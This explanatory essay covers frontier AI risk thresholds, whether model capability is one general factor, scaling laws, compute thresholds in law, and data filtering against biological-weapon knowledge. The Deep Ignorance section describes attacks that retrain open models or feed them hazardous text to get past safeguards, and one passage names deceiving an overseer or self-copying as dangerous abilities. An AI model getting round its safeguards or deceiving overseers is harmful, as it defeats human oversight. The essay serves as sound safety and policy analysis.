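A capability threshold doesn't specify how much danger is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating this directly with a risk threshold, which limits the probability and size of harm, whatever ability causes it. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation.

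An invented example shows how the two kinds of threshold are related. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, and that society will accept a 1% yearly chance of an attack. The present risk is about 0.5%, so the capability threshold should be set where AI doubles each person's chance of success. If better screening of DNA orders then stopped four in five of the attempts that would have succeeded, the threshold could rise to a tenfold increase. If twice as many people tried, it would have to be lowered.

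A risk threshold also makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable only after seeing its model's results. But nobody can estimate these risks well. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to learn from, unlike the decades of flights and accidents in aviation. A company might also be tempted to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They would use training compute, which some laws already use as a limit, only as a first filter. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

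Karnofsky's tripwires are close to this compromise, since he starts from an amount of damage and looks for abilities that could cause it. But he leaves the probability vague, and Koessler and colleagues want somebody to state it. Without a stated probability, two companies could agree on what counts as a catastrophe and still set very different thresholds.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

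In June 2026, the US government acted on its own judgement that particular models were too dangerous to leave available. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July, and that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a voluntary system to give the government early access to top models, and had said it imposed no licensing requirement.

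The directive shows that a state can stop the use of a model within days, while a company's voluntary policy can't force a rival to stop. The directive was also blunt, because it covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version with safeguards, and so did not distinguish between what the model could do and what ordinary users could get it to do. The suspension lasted nineteen days. The underlying model presumably did not become much less capable in that time, so the decision to restore access must have depended on something else, such as its safeguards, who could use it, or how the government judged the danger.

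## Whether AI capability is one quantity or many

A single dangerous level of capability makes sense only if AI abilities rise together. In that case, a model's general ability roughly indicates how well it can plan, break into computers or help a biologist, and each threshold in a company's policy corresponds to a point on one scale. Otherwise, two models with the same overall score could pose very different dangers. People who argue that advanced AI is dangerous by default usually treat capability as one quantity, while those who argue for many thresholds usually reject that view.

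Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human intelligence is one quantity or many. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single quantity, g, explains why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this pattern has held up across many tests and populations, but psychologists still disagree about whether g causes the pattern or only summarizes it.

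### How researchers find a general factor

Suppose that four invented models take three tests and get these percentages:

| Model | Released | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 2023 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 | 80 |

A researcher first calculates the correlation between the scores on each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Here the correlation is 0.96 for maths and writing, and 0.98 for each of the other two pairs.

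The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, called the first principal component, accounts for 98% of the variance in the table, a measure of how spread out the scores are, so one number per model would reproduce the table almost perfectly. If the tests were unrelated and many models took them, the best single number would account for only about a third of the variance.

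Factor analysis, a related method, looks for a hidden quantity behind the scores. It allows for some variation specific to each test, while principal component analysis treats all the variation as part of capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) favors factor analysis for this reason. With either method, researchers speak of a general factor if one quantity accounts for much of the variance and scores on every test rise with it.

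### General factors in language models

Several teams have found a general factor in language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) and Krakauer used principal components.

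| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the general factor of intelligence, known as g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores on cognitive tests. The figures for AI are higher, though they depend a good deal on which models and tests a researcher includes.

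Ruan and colleagues studied base models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in much the same way. The first component of the models' scores was close to an average of all eight tests. The second gave more weight to maths and coding, and the third to programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97% of the variance. The team also used ordinary test results from weaker models to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. This is better evidence for a general factor than a high percentage of variance explained, because the factor helped predict performance on tasks that the researchers had not used to find it.

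Even if a general factor accounts for 80% of the variance in hacking ability, models with the same general score can differ widely at hacking. Suppose hacking scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as IQ scores do. Among models with the same general score, the standard deviation would still be 6.7 points. About one model in twenty would be more than 13 points better or worse at hacking than predicted from its general score.

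### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put AI capability on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of work by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare models across many years in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Direct comparison is hard because tests soon become too easy and developers replace them, so old and new models rarely have scores on the same ones. The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, only about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs.

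They assumed that a model's score on a test follows the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as models improve. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once.

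Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two tests from the current index. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) for a model with a capability of 150 is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. The same model should score 59% on WeirdML.

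Researchers can also use the formula to estimate a model's capability from its score on a benchmark. A score of 59% on WeirdML suggests a capability of about 150, and 25% on ARC-AGI suggests about 140. This lets researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, although Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are neither very high nor very low.

The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100.

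The main assumption is that one number describes everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they assume it for simplicity. If it were true, two models with the same capability would have the same expected score on every test, and every test would rank models in the same order apart from chance.

One check on the assumption is the size of the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores, which are mostly small. On tests with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. The index also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons. But some residuals follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's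 Gemini models did better.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of much the same data. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave high scores to models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". This second result is statistically weak, but it is more believable because it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding and agents.

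### Uneven abilities

Studies that compare AI with people give less clear results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory to divide human thinking into ten domains, and adapts tests that psychologists give to people. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and AGI requires 100%.

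GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for maths and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for visual processing and 0 for storing new long-term memories. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, maths rose from 4 to 10 and reasoning about unfamiliar problems from 0 to 7, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. GPT-5 is now well out of date, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current models, but they show that a large general improvement can leave some abilities unchanged.

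*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that averaging scores across domains can hide the complete absence of one ability behind exceptional strength in another. A system with full marks in nine of ten domains and no ability to store memories would average 90%, but multiplying its ten scores would give 0. An average is appropriate if strengths can make up for weaknesses, while a product is more accurate if a task needs every ability, as a long and secret campaign for power probably would.

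In 2026, the contrast between AI's best and worst performances became much more striking. In August, OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. But he didn't think AI was better than all people at every aspect of mathematics, because a system that was, and that was also so much faster than people, would already have produced a flood of results. That argument was good when he made it, but it stopped holding about two months later, when OpenAI released 372 papers, an event the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*.

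Outside mathematics, models still fail at some simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

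Repetition alone would produce much of that fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. So the best models can nearly always do these simple tasks, but they can't be relied on to do them every time. Almost anyone who can prove a new theorem can also count mugs, so "human level" poorly describes a system that can do the first but sometimes gets the second wrong.

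AI is further behind at physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

### A gap that closed in months

Some weaknesses disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules players must discover by playing. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than 8%, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

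Part of the weakness came from the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its record of a long game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. By November the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97%.

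Some models that did well on the first two ARC-AGI tests did poorly on the third. In results that ARC Prize published, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, they scored 83.9% and 81.7%, respectively. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling scored 2.6%.

The formula behind the Epoch index can fit these results with one capability number per model only if ARC-AGI-3's slope is about thirty times as steep as ARC-AGI-2's. A more natural explanation is that playing an unfamiliar game requires something the earlier puzzles did not measure. The set-up may also explain some of the difference, since it mattered so much for Astra. Either way, two models with similar scores on familiar tests can score very differently on a new one.

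### Why both findings can be true

A correlation shows whether models that are better at one thing are also better at another, but not whether any model is equally good at both. If three models score 50, 70 and 90 in maths, and 10, 15 and 20 at counting objects in pictures, the correlation is perfect, yet the best model is excellent at maths and terrible at counting.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found that the systems differed in overall level but had broadly the same relative strengths and weaknesses. Language, factual memory and social understanding were among the strongest abilities in most systems. Planning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight) were among the weakest.

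If every model has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, uneven abilities are no obstacle to a single dangerous level. Models with the same overall score would have the same abilities, and dangerous abilities would appear in a fixed order as scores rose. Uneven abilities become an obstacle if the pattern changes from model to model, as it did between Sonnet and Inkling.

High correlations can also hide such changes. In the invented table of four models, one number explained 98% of the variance. But in both 2023 and 2026, the model that was better at maths was worse at writing than the other model from that year. The high correlation comes entirely from the gap between old and new models. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different tests produce, and warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates will tend to show higher correlations. Differences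 in model size have a similar effect, because larger models tend to do better at everything.

This matters for danger because a company or government usually chooses among frontier models, not between a new model and one from 2019. Krakauer analysed the periods separately, using four tests. One component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group had just four models, though, and even unrelated scores would produce a large first component in so small a group. The analysis would have to be repeated with more models to show whether the general factor is breaking up.

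The correlations also have more than one possible cause. Epoch AI's analysis of Claudiness describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same test scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Krakauer adds that developers train on overlapping collections of text and tune their models to well-known tests, which could make scores rise together whether or not the models share a general ability.

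Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's extra work on coding did not make its models exceptional at maths. Large investments in specialised training data are also evidence for it, because developers would need less of this data if every skill improved by itself. Progress on WeirdML also did not speed up when progress on maths and coding did. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools, though it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results for comparison. On the other side, early language models did well at many tasks that had previously needed specialised systems, without being trained separately for each one. The truth is probably between the two worlds, with skills that transfer well between some tasks and poorly between others.

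Specialised training can separate abilities. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system, played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. A correlation between abilities across commercial models reflects what developers have chosen to build so far, and someone who wanted a dangerous ability could train a model for that ability alone. The biologists who designed new bacteriophages, for example, used specially adapted models and did not need them to be good at law or poetry.

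The factor studies also leave out many of the abilities that matter most for catastrophic risk. The eight tests that Ruan and colleagues used cover general knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. None of them measures whether a model can deceive an overseer, copy itself to another computer or guide a novice through laboratory work. These abilities may rise with the general factor, but we can't tell from studies that didn't measure them.

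### What would settle the question

Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual to see whether the results follow the general factor. They should in the deep world but need not in the contingent one. No developer can have trained for the test, which is hard to ensure because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Researchers would also have to publish the result whatever it was. Tests that the best models fail get more attention, so a collection of famous failures will make AI look more uneven than it is.

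A more direct experiment would change one ability and measure the others. A developer could make several copies of one model and give each copy extra training in a different area, such as programming, chemistry or negotiation. If the programming training raised programming scores by 10 points and chemistry and negotiation scores by 7 or 8, the abilities would have a common source. If the chemistry and negotiation scores hardly moved, the abilities would be mostly separate. Developers could include dangerous abilities under secure conditions. They would need to repeat the experiment as models grew and training methods changed, because training in one skill might improve other skills more in a large model than in a small one.

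Even if the abilities are separate, they could keep rising together for a long time. Epoch AI points out that developers have the money and methods to improve all of them at once, as long as they can get suitable data and enough computing power. A single scale of capability could then remain a useful guide to danger, but only while developers kept paying to improve every ability. It would fail first for a model whose developer had concentrated on one ability.

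## How compute, training data and other inputs set what a model can do

Whether a model's abilities rise together depends largely on what its developers put into it. They can use more computing power, more or different data, better algorithms or more post-training, and whoever runs the finished model can give it more time to work. Because each input can change while the others stay the same, two developers can reach the same dangerous ability with different combinations of inputs, and a developer limited in one input may still reach it by changing the others.

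Several laws focus on training compute because it is a single number that a company can calculate before training starts. It reflects only some of the inputs that determine what a model can do.

| Input | What a developer can change | Does training compute reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | The number of parameters, which are mostly weights | Yes |
| Amount of data | The number of tokens, which are words or parts of words | Yes |
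| Kind of data | The subjects, languages and tasks in the data | No |
| Algorithms | The design of the network and the method of training | No |
| Post-training | The examples and rewards | Only the number of operations |
| Run-time compute | How long the model works on an answer, and how many attempts it makes | No |

### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size and the amount of data. The best-known one dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, describe the result. The loss L approximately followed

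L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used their findings to train a larger model, Chinchilla, which gave the law its name.

The 1.69 is the lowest possible error, since nobody could predict every next word of a text. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from too little data. Training takes about 6ND operations, because for each token the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

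Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. With these values, the second term is 0.08 and the third is 0.16, so the loss is about 1.94. The loss is calculated with natural logarithms, so the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice between seven equally likely tokens (e^1.94 is about 7).

Suppose the developers have no more data but can make the model as large as they like. The second term shrinks towards zero while the third stays at 0.16, so the loss stays above about 1.85 however much compute they use. To reach 1.80, they would need at least 5.7 trillion tokens, even with an infinitely large model.

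The loss also depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and data. If they had a hundred times as much compute and spent it all on a larger model, the loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.87. If they instead made the model and the data each ten times larger, it would fall to 1.81. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should double the data whenever they double the size of the model.

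The law predicts a model's average loss over all kinds of text. Two models with the same loss could know different things, if one predicted chemistry papers better and the other novels.

### How far to trust the numbers

The advice to increase model size and data together has held up better than the numbers in the formula. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their best fit was

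L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366.

By this formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, and no amount of data would be enough to reach 1.80 because that is below the floor. But the estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, so we can't tell whether a loss of 1.80 is possible.

Two mistakes explain most of the difference. The original team's software stopped searching for the best fit too early, as the team later confirmed, and the team rounded its published numbers too heavily. In the worked example, correcting only the rounding lowers the minimum training data needed for a loss of 1.80 from 5.7 trillion tokens to 3.9 trillion.

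The original paper also put the exponent for how model size should grow with compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed from the same chart that the range should have been more than forty times wider. It put the exponent at about 0.5, which supports the advice to scale model size and training data equally.

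Fitting such a law is hard even without mistakes. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a computer searches for the five best-fitting numbers from each of 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. Rather different sets of numbers can fit the same training runs almost equally well but give different predictions for much larger runs. The law is therefore a good guide to whether more compute or data of the same kind will help, but it doesn't reliably predict the exact loss of a model a hundred times larger than any in the original experiments.

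Companies also have good reason to depart from the recommended balance because they have to run the model after training it. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would need 3.6 trillion tokens to reach the same loss. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but each answer would take half as much. So when two models are equally good, one may have used more training compute simply because its developer wanted it to be cheaper to run.

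### When new text runs short

People have written only so much text, and developers can't buy more of it the way they buy chips. One response is to train on the same text several times. The formula treats every token as new, but a model learns less from a page each time it sees it. Suppose developers train a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens ten times. The original formula gives a loss of 1.94 if the repetition is useless and 1.86 if it is as good as new text, and the true result would be somewhere in between.

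Another response is to train on synthetic data, which is data generated by AI models. It is most useful where a program can check it. For example, a model can attempt a maths problem many times, and the developer can keep only the solutions that pass the check. In subjects with no such check, a new model may learn the errors of the model that generated its training data.

In subjects where answers can be checked, such as programming and mathematics, a developer can use compute to generate training data, so a shortage of text limits progress less. This would tend to make a model's abilities more uneven, because synthetic data would keep improving it in those subjects after new text on other subjects had run low.

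### The same compute with different data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how the subject matter of training data affects what a model can do. They trained several language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations per model by the 6ND rule. For some of the models, they removed text related to biological weapons from the data.

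The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for specialist terms. If it found at least two, a small language model judged whether the document concerned the hazardous subject. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first one caught, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much compute as training, so it would add little to a developer's costs.

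O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with harmless questions about related biology and laboratory methods. Some questions were easy to guess, and the longest of the four answers was correct 46% of the time, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, where models had to assess each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

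The filtered models were also hard to retrain. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps (about 305 million tokens), and the models remained resistant. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

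This result is good evidence that the kind of training data affects what a model can do, since the models had the same size, amount of data and training compute. It is weaker evidence that filtering would make a leading model safe. The attack took only 17 hours on two chips and used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so a well-funded attacker could go much further. The models were also far smaller than today's best, and a stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology left in the training data.

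Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the team gave the filtered models the summary of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text could read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps.

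O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing hazardous facts with false ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then added the new versions to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

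If filtering worked on large models, a system could become much more capable in general without gaining one dangerous kind of knowledge, and its general score would be a poor guide to that danger. But filtering is easier for biology than for other dangerous abilities, because knowledge of particular viruses comes from a fairly distinct body of text. Hacking is harder to filter out because it uses the same skills as fixing software flaws. A developer who removed everything useful for hacking would remove much of what makes a model good at programming.

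### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same compute and data, for example through a better network design or a better way of adjusting the weights. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute is needed to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues, whose work led to the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now, and less than 10^25 after about fifteen months.

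Heim and Koessler (2024) reported in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the compute used in large training runs was also growing, by about fourfold a year. Combined with the gains from better methods, this growth would have the same effect as a 24-fold yearly increase in compute alone.

The effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only part of the network. This design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A group that could only afford small runs would gain very little from copying it, so a sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency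 at the frontier does not mean that everyone can produce dangerous abilities with a sixth of the compute.

Davidson asks whether AI could bring about explosive progress by improving algorithms alone, without more chips. He thinks such an explosion is less likely if the new algorithms give their full benefit only in larger training runs. But he expects this effect to be small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

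In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a note on the forum LessWrong, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training.

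The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov says in reply to that note that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. The disclosure therefore shows that a model can advance the frontier with fewer operations than that, but not how many the best models used.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it to test new ideas, produce synthetic data and run reinforcement learning. A company may need thousands of experiments to discover a method that it can then use in one training run. Its total supply of chips could therefore be a better predictor of how fast it will progress than the size of any single run.

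### Post-training and compute at run time

Post-training can greatly change what a model does while its pretraining stays almost the same. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904, and the later reasoning model o3 had a loss of 0.902. These losses come from different text than Chinchilla's, so they are not comparable with 1.94. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

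OpenAI's gains from GPT-4o to o1 and o3 came partly from post-training and partly from using more compute per answer. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well, and without that training, the extra compute would help much less.

Run-time compute for a single answer is small compared with training compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model of Chinchilla's size would use about 1.4 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Training it took about 420 million times as many. A user can therefore use a thousand times the usual amount of compute on one hard problem, and the total will still be a tiny fraction of the training compute.

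Extra run-time compute, such as letting a model attempt a problem many times, helps more when someone or something can recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent. Ten attempts will include at least one correct answer 89% of the time, and a reliable automatic check would find it. Without a check, a user who picks one of the ten at random is still right only 20% of the time. Extra run-time compute is therefore more useful for finding software flaws, where a program can test each attempt, than for planning laboratory work, where a test may take weeks.

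Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, and the number of chips they can get then determines how much work the model can do.

The spread of these methods may explain why AI progress has recently sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 on the Epoch index. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Neither company has had a second speed-up of that kind. He suggests that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

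nostalgebraist's explanation for Anthropic's faster progress is a new kind of training, whereas METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of it. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A new kind of training might raise the pace once and leave it there, while AI that speeds up research could raise the pace again each time the AI improves. The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation, but Anthropic's coding agents also became much more useful in late 2025, so timing alone can't show which explanation is right.

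### Legal limits stated in compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order from October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

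California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York use a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

At Chinchilla's ratio of twenty training tokens per parameter, a run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, would train a model of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. A run of 10^26 operations would train one of about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Chinchilla itself used about one-seventeenth of the European threshold.

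Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is a good first filter. Developers can easily calculate training compute, and can estimate it before there is a model to test. Outsiders can check it, because large runs need many chips. An Nvidia A100, a common chip of the early 2020s, performs at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week, so a run of 10^26 would occupy about 10,000 of them for a year. Training cost rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts small companies. A developer who avoids the threshold by using less compute will generally get a weaker model.

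They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they don't claim that AI becomes dangerous at the threshold. On this view, crossing 10^25 operations is a reason to examine a model more closely. They recommend that regulators choose safeguards only after testing the model.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she overlooks the thresholds' purpose. They agreed that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability, but expected this to happen gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

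The disclosures of 2026 support Hooker's argument that compute thresholds become obsolete. If most of Anthropic's new models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a rule covering only individual models above that threshold would miss several it was meant to catch. A rule covering the whole company would still apply if even one of its models crossed the threshold. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier in the future without slowing its research or ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run.

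Sixfold gains each year for three years would make training 216 times as efficient. An ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would then take about 4.6 × 10^23 now, less than Chinchilla used. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the new algorithms help less in small runs, but it would have to be more than two hundred times higher for the old threshold to mark the same level of ability as it did in 2023.

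Heim and Koessler's practical points from 2024 still hold, since compute remains as easy to calculate and check, and developers still know roughly how much they will use before training begins. But their advice that regulators count only pretraining has become harder to justify. They gave it partly because post-training then used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, or 14% in the largest case they knew of. Even then, they estimated that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Reinforcement learning now takes a larger share of compute, so a count that leaves it out would miss much of the compute used and much of the resulting improvement. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act recommends counting post-training and the production of synthetic data.

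The obvious remedy is a lower threshold. Anthropic has asked for one of 10^25 operations since June 2026, according to 机器之心. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objects that this would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors, and says that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He gave that figure four days before Kaplan's article appeared, and it now looks too high for most of Anthropic's models. His worry about cost is still reasonable, and it would grow with time. If regulators lowered a threshold of 10^25 sixfold every year to keep up with algorithmic progress, in three years it would be about twice the compute that O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their research models, and universities' models would soon exceed it.

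Regulators could keep the compute threshold high enough to spare such groups if they also used other tests. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability evaluations, which would catch efficient models, and the number of users, which would catch widely used ones. Both are usually unavailable before training starts, so regulators would lose some of the advance notice that made compute attractive.

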